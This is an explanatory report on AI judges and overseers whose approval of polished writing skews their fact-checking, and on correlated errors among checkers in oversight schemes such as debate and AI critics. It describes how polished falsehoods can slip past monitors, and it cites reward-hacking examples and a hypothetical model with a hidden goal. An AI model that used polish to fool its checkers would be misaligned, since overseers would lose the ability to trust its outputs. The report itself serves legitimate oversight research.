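# AI overseers whose approval and factual assessment are entangled

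## What AI overseers judge, and how approval can colour fact-checking

An AI overseer is a model that grades, checks or monitors another model's output, either alone or to help a human. The most common kind is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score a response or choose between responses. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most chatbot responses can't be checked against an answer key. A judge usually has to assess, among other things, whether a response is true and whether it is clear, useful and pleasant to read. If its judgement of quality affects its judgement of truth, a well-written falsehood gets a higher factual score than a clumsy one, and any oversight scheme that relies on a separate check of the facts is weaker than it seems.

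### What a judge reads and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and set out its basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge gives a numerical score to one response to a question. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to check against. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That figure measures agreement about which response people prefer, not about which response is true.

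A minimal judge prompt, made up for illustration, might read:

> Here is a question and an answer. Score the answer from 0 to 10 for correctness and from 0 to 10 for style. Then give one overall score from 0 to 10.

Published templates often mix the two more tightly than this. One in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a single number "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", and the default template of Zheng and colleagues lists accuracy alongside relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. A 7 from such a prompt could mean a true answer in dull prose or a lively answer with a mistake. *TrustJudge* (2025), by contrast, uses one prompt for helpfulness and another for deciding which of two responses is more factually accurate.

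Rubrics are meant to break a judge's single score into parts. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and the judge gives each one its own sub-score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give each dimension of quality a graded score, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. It also lists independence between criteria as one of a rubric's defining properties. Even when the criteria are independent, a judge's sub-scores may not be, and this has to be tested empirically. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

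Developers use these verdicts in three main ways. In benchmarks, judges' scores rank models against each other. In training, the score becomes the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Judges can also give human raters a score, an explanation or a list of doubtful claims to help them make the decision themselves. Other uses include content moderation and loops in which a judge decides whether a draft needs another revision, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026).

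When a rubric supplies the reward, the judge scores each criterion separately and the training program computes a weighted sum of the scores, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents the sum's ability to combine objective and subjective aspects of a response as a strength. But the weights only work as the designer intended if the correctness score measures correctness.

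### A simple model of the factual verdict

Approval, in what follows, is the overseer's overall sense that a response is good, as it appears in an overall score or a preference. (Nothing depends on whether a model has a "sense" of anything beyond the scores it produces.) Factual assessment is the overseer's verdict on whether the statements in the response are true. A linear model is enough to show how the factual verdict could go wrong:

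F = aT + bQ + error

Here F is the factual score that the judge gives, and T is the truth of the response, as an ideal checker would grade it. Q is the impression made by everything except truth, such as fluency, length, tone, confidence, or a well-known name at the top. The coefficient a measures how strongly F depends on T, and b measures how strongly it depends on Q. Entanglement means that b is not zero. This is a causal claim, meaning that if someone changes Q and leaves T alone, F changes by b times that amount. The coefficient b could also be negative, since a judge might mark down slick prose as suspicious, and that judge's factual assessment would be just as entangled.

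Take the question of how long sunlight needs to reach the Earth. The right figure is a little over eight minutes. One response reads "About 12 minutes." Another reads "Sunlight reaches the Earth in about 12 minutes, the time that light needs to make the journey from the Sun." The polished sentence makes the same claim as the plain one and no further claim, so T is 0 for both, while Q is 0 for the plain version and 1 for the polished one. Putting "8" in place of "12" raises T to 1. With a at 6, b at either 0 or 2, and no error, the scores out of ten are:

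| Response | Factual score if b = 0 | Factual score if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, "12 minutes" (false) | 0 | 0 |
| Polished, "12 minutes" (false) | 0 | 2 |
| Plain, "8 minutes" (true) | 6 | 6 |
| Polished, "8 minutes" (true) | 6 | 8 |

Even with b at 2, this judge ranks both true answers above both false ones. Entanglement may do little harm where the truth is easy to see. It does more harm where a is small, meaning the judge can barely tell true from false. If a were 1 instead of 6, the polished false answer would outscore the plain true one by 2 points to 1.

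The same b distorts a weighted reward. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.7 and style a weight of 0.3, and both are scored from 0 to 1, a scale on which the table's b becomes 0.2. Going from plain to polished should add 0.3 to the reward, but it adds 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 because polish raises the correctness score as well as the style score.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, define scoring bias similarly. An unbiased judge's expected score stays the same when a change to an answer preserves its factual content and logical structure. Some of their changes leave the answer's text untouched and add, for example, the label "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of it, or a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. Because their judges return one score for the whole answer, a shift in that score shows that surface cues affect approval, but not whether they also affect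 the judge's assessment of the facts.

Estimating b takes many pairs of scores, because the error term can be large enough to make a single pair unreliable. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the responses the same and reversed the order in which the scoring prompt described its five score levels. GPT-4o then gave a different score to about 24% of the responses in one test set, BiGGen Bench.

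### The halo effect in human raters

The idea behind the model is a century old and comes from the study of people. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression spreads into scores for separate qualities. Entanglement is close to being the special case in which the separate quality is truth. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, repeats Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique and at 0.64 with those for character, which looks too high to reflect the cadets' real qualities. But Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, pointed out that such correlations cannot show that the effect exists, since people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. For their experiment, they filmed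 two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a marked accent, who was warm and respectful of students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 students saw one version. Those who saw the warm version liked him much better (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale), and most of them found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students also rated his accent worse in the cold version. Another 34 students watched with the sound off and rated his appearance and mannerisms about the same in both versions, so it seems the difference did not arise simply because he smiled more in the warm one.

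Most of the students the researchers asked denied that liking or disliking the man had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. A rater's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of what caused a rating, and it seems sensible to be similarly cautious about the explanations LLM judges write beside their scores. It is less clear how far the other findings apply to LLM judges' fact-checking. There is no right answer to whether an accent is appealing, and liking someone may influence judgements of taste more easily than judgements about facts such as the speed of light. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the word "halo" to language models that score essays, but the human experiments are only a reason to check whether b is above zero in a model's factual verdicts.

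### When good and true go together for other reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's complaint about correlations applies equally to LLM judges. In any large batch of responses, the factual scores will probably correlate with all the other scores, and this can happen without any bias.

Polished answers may really be true more often, because writers who take care over a sentence may also take care over the figure in it. Suppose that 90 out of 100 polished answers about sunlight say eight minutes, and only 60 out of 100 plain ones do. A judge that adds 6 points for truth (a = 6) and none for polish (b = 0) gives the polished answers a mean factual score of 5.4 and the plain ones 3.6. The 1.8-point gap is due entirely to truth. In general, the gap is a times the difference in the rate of truth, plus b, and someone who has only the scores cannot tell how much comes from each part. Comparing a polished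 answer that says "12 minutes" with a plain one that says the same removes the part due to truth. Statistical adjustment for truth can do a similar job, but only as well as the truth labels allow. If the labels miss some errors, and polished answers contain fewer of those errors, polish will appear to sway a judge that is actually scoring truth correctly.

Researchers who study human ratings call the deserved part of a halo true halo and the rest illusory halo, and they have had a hard time separating the two. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) suggested a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. Solomonson and Lance (1997) found that raters' general impressions influenced their ratings of different qualities about equally, however closely those qualities were actually related, which suggests that the size of the true correlation doesn't predict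 the size of the bias. Eckes and Jin (2022) are more hopeful in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*. They used a statistical model that sorts raters into those with and without illusory halo, and in one set of German-language exam essays it identified three of the twelve raters as possible cases. But the model fitted the data no better than a simpler one without halo, so the method is far from settled.

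A correlation can also arise because a detected error rightly lowers approval. A judge reads the polished sentence about sunlight, notices the "12", marks the claim as false and gives the answer an overall score of 2 despite its polish. The plain "About 12 minutes" gets a 1. Low factual scores and low approval go together here, as they should, because a wrong answer to a factual question is a bad answer. The factual assessment is influencing approval. Q excludes truth by definition, so b is still zero. A correlation between a judge's overall score and its correctness sub-score is therefore not in itself a sign of entanglement.

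The bias at issue is the influence in the other direction, where the judge rejects the plain "About 12 minutes" but passes the polished sentence with the same figure, or at least scores it higher for accuracy. Zheng and colleagues give an example of what this can look like. They took answers that contained numbered lists and padded them with rephrased copies of the same items, adding no information. Given an original answer about molecular biology and its padded version, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded one and called it more "accurate". This is one verdict from a 2023 model, so it doesn't show how large b is in general.

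A positive b is sometimes sensible. If polished answers are right 90% of the time and plain ones 60%, a judge that doesn't know how long sunlight takes to reach Earth will give better verdicts on average if it takes polish into account. Nisbett and Wilson make a related distinction in people between a weak halo effect, in which the general impression fills in for missing information, and a strong one, in which it alters judgements that the rater had enough information to make independently. They took their own results as support for the strong effect. Relying on polish seems reasonable when a judge has to guess, but it creates two problems for oversight. The 90% holds for one population of answers, and a model in training can learn to write polished sentences without learning the facts, which makes polish a much less reliable cue. Also, anyone who treats such a judge's style and correctness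 scores as two pieces of evidence is partly counting the same evidence twice.

A judge that has the relevant knowledge can still reach a wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly calculated the cost of a basket of books as $280 when working alone. When it judged two answers to the same problem, it endorsed the answer of $295 and wrote out 100 + 90 + 90 = 295 in support. In 20 trials on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and 3 times when it had a reference answer. Nothing in these cases suggests that the wrong answers were especially well expressed. Seeing a proposed answer seems to have been enough to mislead GPT-4, which would make these failures part of the error term and not of bQ. An experiment on entanglement therefore has to show the judge the same wrong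 answer in both conditions and change only how good it looks.

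## Why oversight schemes need fact checks that fail independently

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard, or too plentiful, for unaided people to check. The main proposals use more AI, either to help a human judge or to replace one. Their designs differ, but all of them depend at some point on a judge who can tell a true statement from a false one that reads just as well, and an entangled judge is bad at this. The natural remedy is to add a second checker, though how much this helps depends on whether it errs on the same claims as the first. The proposals need independent verification, a factual check whose mistakes depend neither on approval nor on the mistakes of the model under review.

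### What the proposals assume about the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The suggested instruction is to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing", which combines truth and usefulness in one verdict. Since one agent's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's falsehoods. The scheme rests on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

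A refutation only helps if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They also worried that a judge might see an agent caught out on one misleading point and still believe its other, more emotionally convincing point. There is some experimental support for this worry. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical changes to one side's case moved 369 people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. One of the four claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) is that doing well at the debate game implies that a system is mostly honest. But if judges reward polish, an agent can do well without being honest.

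An AI critic makes a human judge's job easier by writing down what is wrong with an answer, so the person only has to decide whether the criticism is right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) rely on the assumption that evaluating the criticism is easier than evaluating the answer, much as confirming a bug is easier than finding one. They were worried about entanglement in human evaluators, because a model might learn to give answers that look good to them but are flawed in ways that exploit their biases. They hoped that an equally capable critic would help people notice the flaws.

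Saunders and colleagues used the same model to answer questions and to critique the answers, and trained it on both tasks together. They counted this as an advantage, since the critic should be able to recognize any mistake that the answering model can recognize. But if the model has wrongly learned that sunlight takes 12 minutes to reach the Earth, the critic has presumably learned the same error. Critics can also report mistakes that don't exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's critics found more bugs in code than paid reviewers did, but also invented bugs that could mislead the people they were meant to help. A person using such a critic still has to tell true criticisms from merely plausible ones.

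Recursive reward modelling extends this kind of help into a chain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes a version in which people train a first agent with their own feedback, use it to help them evaluate a second, more capable agent, and so on. The method relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. In one example, an agent writes research papers and a helper agent checks whether the experiments were done correctly and the text reports the results accurately. The helper also assesses whether each paper is clear, interesting and novel. This is the same mix of criteria that makes an LLM judge's score hard to interpret. The paper leaves open whether errors would accumulate along the chain, and suggests ensembles of agents as one way to reduce them. It also notes that all the agents might share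 parameters or be copies of one agent. An ensemble of such agents would probably repeat many of the same errors.

When AI feedback is based on written principles, humans no longer make most individual judgments. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a language model compares two responses under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. Its choices train a second model, whose scores serve as the reward. The principles concern harm, so this scheme relies less on fact-checking than the other three. Still, Bai and colleagues support using AI supervisors only if the supervisors keep pace with the systems they supervise and remain aligned with their designers' goals. One principle combines a question about which response is less harmful with an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. A principle about accuracy written in the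 same style would instruct the model to mix approval with factual assessment. Using several principles made the scores more robust, but the same model applied all of them.

### Two checkers that each miss a fifth of the false claims

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for what happens when two checkers accept the same false claim. Nobody gets a warning in that case, because the checkers don't disagree. If the first checker accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

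J = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that would occur by chance. The rest is the overlap due to correlation. With both miss rates at 20%, the product is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, so J = 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Out of 1,000 false claims, each checker alone misses 200, and together they do as follows:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | First checker's 200 misses that the second catches |
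|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 (4%) | 160 |
| 0.5 | 120 (12%) | 80 |
| 1 | 200 (20%) | 0 |

The last row is a ceiling. Two checkers can't jointly miss more claims than the better of them misses alone, whatever the cause of their errors. This is the upper of the two Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two checkers that each miss a fifth of false claims could in principle miss entirely different fifths, so the lower bound on the share they both miss is zero. The bound rises above zero only for very lenient checkers. For example, two checkers that each accept 60% of false claims must both accept at least 20% of them, however different the checkers are.

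The correlation also affects how much a developer can conclude from the checkers' agreement. Suppose there are 1,000 true claims alongside the 1,000 false ones, and both checkers accept all the true ones. If their errors are independent, 40 of the 1,040 jointly accepted claims are false, or 3.8%. The false share rises to 10.7% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 16.7% at a correlation of 1, the same as with a single checker.

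Making the checkers more accurate can reduce false agreement more than making them less correlated. Starting from the middle row, halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers false agreement from 12% to 8%, while halving both miss rates and leaving the correlation at 0.5 lowers it to 5.5%. A more diverse but less accurate pair of checkers could easily be worse overall.

### What training does to an entangled checker

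So far the miss rate has been a fixed number, but an entangled checker's miss rate depends on how the false claims are written. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of plain false claims and 40% of polished ones. A developer who tests it on an even mix will measure a miss rate of 25%. If training teaches a model to polish all its claims, the checker will miss 40% of the false ones, even though the checker itself hasn't changed.

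Training can produce this shift without anyone intending it. In the even mix, the checker accepts 200 of every 500 polished false claims and 50 of every 500 plain ones, so 80% of the false claims it accepts are polished. Suppose a new version of the model learns from the accepted claims, and 80% of its own false claims are polished too. The checker now accepts 34% of them. After another round, about 94% are polished and the checker accepts 38%, and with further rounds the acceptance rate approaches 40%. The model may also be learning to make fewer false claims, since the checker rejects most of them. But a growing share of the remaining false claims are polished, the type the checker is worst at catching, so the 25% acceptance rate that the developer measured at the start is out of date.

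Real training is messier than this, but it does find what a scorer happens to reward. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned rising scores from that model while its true score in the game plummeted. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long against AI feedback added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most hostile prompts. Neither result concerns facts, but both show that a scorer can look adequate on the outputs available before training and be unreliable on the outputs that training produces. The usual response is to change what the reward measures, and training experiments that reward truth and quality separately test directly whether that works.

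### Shared errors and entanglement are different faults

Entanglement is a property of a single model, so it doesn't determine whether two models share errors. Two checkers might both have learned from the same bad web page that sunlight takes 12 minutes to reach Earth. They will accept the claim in any wording, so neither is entangled on this point, but they will always fail together on it. Conversely, one checker might be lenient towards long answers and another towards short ones. Both are entangled, but they tend to be fooled by different claims, so a developer who used both would catch a fair number of false claims.

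Researchers can detect entanglement by changing only how good a claim looks, but this test doesn't reveal errors that a judge shares with the model it is checking. To find those, they can give both models the same claims and count how often both are wrong. Asking for accuracy in a separate prompt might make the judge rely less on polish, but it can't correct a false belief that both models share.

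Each fault can cause the other. For example, two checkers might share a taste for polished writing, each accepting 10% of plain false claims and 40% of polished false ones. If their errors are otherwise independent, they jointly accept 5 of 500 plain false claims (1%) and 80 of 500 polished ones (16%). That makes 85 of 1,000, whereas two checkers with unrelated errors and the same overall miss rate of 25% would jointly accept about 63. The shared taste produces a correlation of 0.12 between their errors, even if they share no false beliefs.

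If training then makes every false claim polished, the pair accepts 160 out of 1,000. The correlation falls to zero because polish no longer varies, so it can't make the two checkers succeed or fail together. A developer who tracked only the correlation would think the checkers had become more independent, even though the number of false claims they both accepted had nearly doubled.

Shared error may also lead to entanglement. This is more speculative, but it seems likely in at least two situations. First, models may have the same gap in their knowledge. A checker may rely on polish when it has to guess, and if it shares a gap with the answering model, it has to guess exactly where that model is likely to be wrong. Second, developers may train a new judge on labels that existing judges agreed on. If those judges jointly accept polished falsehoods more often than plain ones, the new judge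 will learn from the labels to treat polish as a sign of truth.

### How alike models' errors are

Several groups have measured shared error directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that accurate models agree a lot for a good reason. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, removes this:

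CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar.

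Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in its band. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Wrong answer keys might explain a little of it. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are marked as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of the errors as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the most striking case, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though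 the two have no publicly stated connection. Both studies cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't confirm whether the trend has continued. If it has, the leading models of late 2026 make even more similar mistakes.

In the other experiment by Goel and colleagues, which is closer to fact-checking, nine judge models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 problems as correct or incorrect without a reference answer. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for the marked model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the problems (51% versus 41%).

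This result has two possible explanations. A judge may accept a similar model's wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake, which is shared error. Or it may favor a familiar way of writing and reasoning, which would be entanglement. Shared error seems the simpler explanation, because the similarity score is based on multiple-choice answers and contains no information about style. But models with similar training probably also write alike, and the experiment didn't vary style separately. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

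Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent votes equivalent to k votes with average correlation ρ. For these nine judges, whose average correlation was 0.39, it gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the judges had been independent. Kohli counts departures from the majority of 100 human annotators as errors, and many of the items were chosen because the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors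 may be defensible readings. This is less of a concern in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% there, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Finding false agreement without an answer key

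All of these measurements require known right answers, which an overseer in actual use usually doesn't have. The November 2026 study by Gorbett and colleagues partly avoids this problem by using pairs of complementary claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and anyone can see this without knowing arithmetic. If two checkers each accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood.

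Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which both checkers accept both claims in a contradictory pair the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower. Suppose two checkers both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one checker accepts only the false claim, for instance by accepting "larger" and rejecting "smaller". When both checkers accept only the false claim, their verdicts look just like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the two cases can't be distinguished using any amount of unlabelled data without further assumptions. The floor is therefore least useful for checkers that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

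The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets. It compared two ways of getting a verdict from a model. One was the text verdict, the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the verdict from the model's internal activations. Left alone, the text verdicts said "yes" far too readily, and pairs of them accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues therefore raised the threshold until the text verdicts accepted claims as often as the probes did. Averaged over model pairs and datasets, false agreement then broke down as follows:

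| Type of verdict | Expected from miss rates alone | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Probe | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts (0.28 against 0.25), even though the probes had some advantage in the comparison because only they had learned from labelled examples.

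False agreement was also a large share of all agreement on the harder material. On the datasets of reading questions, textual inference and film reviews, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two text verdicts jointly accepted were false, and the floor could certify between 2% and 11% without labels. On simple factual statements the share was below 3%. These were fixed claims from existing datasets, and the models had to answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. Nobody had optimised the claims to get past a checker, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same pairs would do after the kind of selection described above. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors would be more correlated if one model were judging another's writing.

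### Whether a checker from another family is enough

Developers often pick a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowers the correlation between mistakes, from 0.36 within model families to 0.26 across them for one type of probe. But false agreement for that probe only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and for the other type it was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters a great deal, and model family is a poor guide to it. The researchers recommend measuring each candidate pair on realistic data, which seems right, although it takes more work than choosing a checker from a different company.

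An earlier study, Gorbett and Jana's *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (March 2026), looks more encouraging. They had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer without generating any text. They measured how improbable each word was under the second model, and treated a high average as a sign that the answer was wrong. They scored this measure by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the measure averaged 0.73, against 0.60 for the answering model's own uncertainty. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct scored only 0.52, so these small checking models seem to have contained useful information that their stated verdicts didn't convey.

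On MMLU, a checker of the same size from another family did as well as a much stronger one. The accuracy gap between the checker and the model it checked had almost no relation to how well the sign worked (a correlation of 0.12, well within chance), and the best results came from pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. On TriviaQA, which tests open-ended recall, stronger checkers did better (a correlation of 0.63), and pairs with a large accuracy gap scored 0.78 on average, against 0.59 for pairs with a small one. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost exactly as accurate, the sign scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A plausible explanation is that a checker can recognise a wrong option as long as its blind spots differ from the other model's, but has to know the actual fact to catch a wrong name or date, and two models of similar size may be missing the same facts.

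The MMLU result is weaker support for mixing families than it first appears. Each of the four larger models came from a different family, so there were no same-family pairs of equal size to compare the mixed pairs with. Models of equal size weren't always equally accurate either. In the best pair shown, the checker was right on 72% of questions and the answering model on 56%. The seven models were also very small by the standards of late 2026, with at most 8 billion parameters. The sign is also entangled with wording, since, as Gorbett and Jana acknowledge, a checker can find a correct answer improbable just because it would have worded it differently.

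### Why splitting up the task doesn't remove the problem

Debate and recursive reward modelling both try to avoid hard judgements by breaking them into easier ones. A person who can't assess a long argument may still be able to assess the one step two debaters disagree about. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) argued that this approach fails when the easier judgements have to be combined. Irving co-wrote both that paper and the original debate proposal, which had already warned that combining several lines of evidence is straightforward when they simply add up but may not be otherwise.

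Their main example is a developer that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe. Ten research papers each provide some evidence that the model isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't, and the developer starts from even odds. If the ten results are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 1, a probability of 99.9%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption, so that the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. A judge could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still approve a badly overconfident conclusion. Debate is of limited help here because it works by narrowing a dispute to a single faulty step, and no single paper is faulty.

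Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be worse when AI does the research. Agents may share weights, training data and methods, and agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. If a reward model rewards polish, every agent trained with it would learn to favour polish, including any that later check the others' work. They also expect training for human approval to affect research as it does single claims, leaving the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some dependencies are hard to find even when looking for them, because a group of papers can be linked as a whole when no two of them are correlated.

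This argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment, and it is stronger for some questions than others. A checker asked how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth can consult an astronomical table and has little to recombine. The argument is strongest where the final verdict weighs many uncertain judgements and nobody can safely wait to see whether it was right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can correctly combine predictions about correlated events, and developing oversight methods that explicitly model the correlations. They also consider having an agent pick a few key papers for people to check in detail. This would leave fewer correlations to account for, but the result would depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

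## Do a judge's separate scores measure separate things?

The simplest evidence about entanglement is how closely a judge's rubric scores for different qualities, such as correctness and style, correlate across hundreds of responses. The scores have discriminant validity if they can differ when the qualities do. For example, a gracefully written answer that says sunlight takes 12 minutes to reach the Earth, when it takes about 8, should score high for style and low for correctness. If the two scores always rise and fall together, the second gives the developer no additional information.

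### Five criteria that behave like one

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran this check on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The researchers had the judge give a verdict on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then an overall verdict, each on a five-point scale, and told it in the prompt not to mix the criteria. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, none of which was a leading model even in 2025.

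The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93, where 1 means that two criteria rank everything in the same order. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, because five criteria in the rubric function almost as a single score.

Even a perfect judge would be expected to give highly correlated scores here, for at least two reasons. First, the rubric's definitions overlap. It defines a correct answer as one that is factually right, has no typos, and follows any instructions about style and formatting, so a judge that follows the rubric will let some style into its correctness score. Second, the answers behind these correlations came from models of very different ability, ranging from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a 2022 model with only 125 million parameters. A very weak model gives answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly written, and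 a perfect judge would mark them down on every criterion. Arena-Hard Auto has no answer key, so nobody can say how high the correlations would have been for a perfect judge.

The judges also wrote all six verdicts in one reply, which could have contributed because an early verdict can influence the later ones. Feuer and colleagues tested this by having judges score correctness, conciseness or style alone. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and the researchers conclude that scoring everything at once didn't cause the failures they found. That seems too strong. Models this far apart could keep their ranking even if the correctness verdicts on many individual answers changed, and fact-checking depends on the verdicts on individual answers.

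Some of the same researchers had found signs of the problem a year earlier in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), which used the same benchmark and four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the ranked models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the style score, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. The researchers then altered the answers of the top-ranked model, a small version of Llama 3 that the benchmark placed above GPT-4. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

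These numbers mostly measure approval. The 13% drop was in the overall score, and a judge could have spotted every false statement but given them little weight. The two changes also differed in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer while the error was in one place.

### How much of the overall verdict the rubric explains

If a judge forms its overall verdict from its sub-scores, a weighted sum of the sub-scores should predict the verdict. The 2025 study tests this with a regression:

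o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict in one comparison, f₁ to f₅ are the five sub-scores, and the β weights are the ones that fit the judge's verdicts best. The error ε is whatever the weighted sum gets wrong. If ô is the predicted verdict and ō the average verdict, the share of variation that the sub-scores explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

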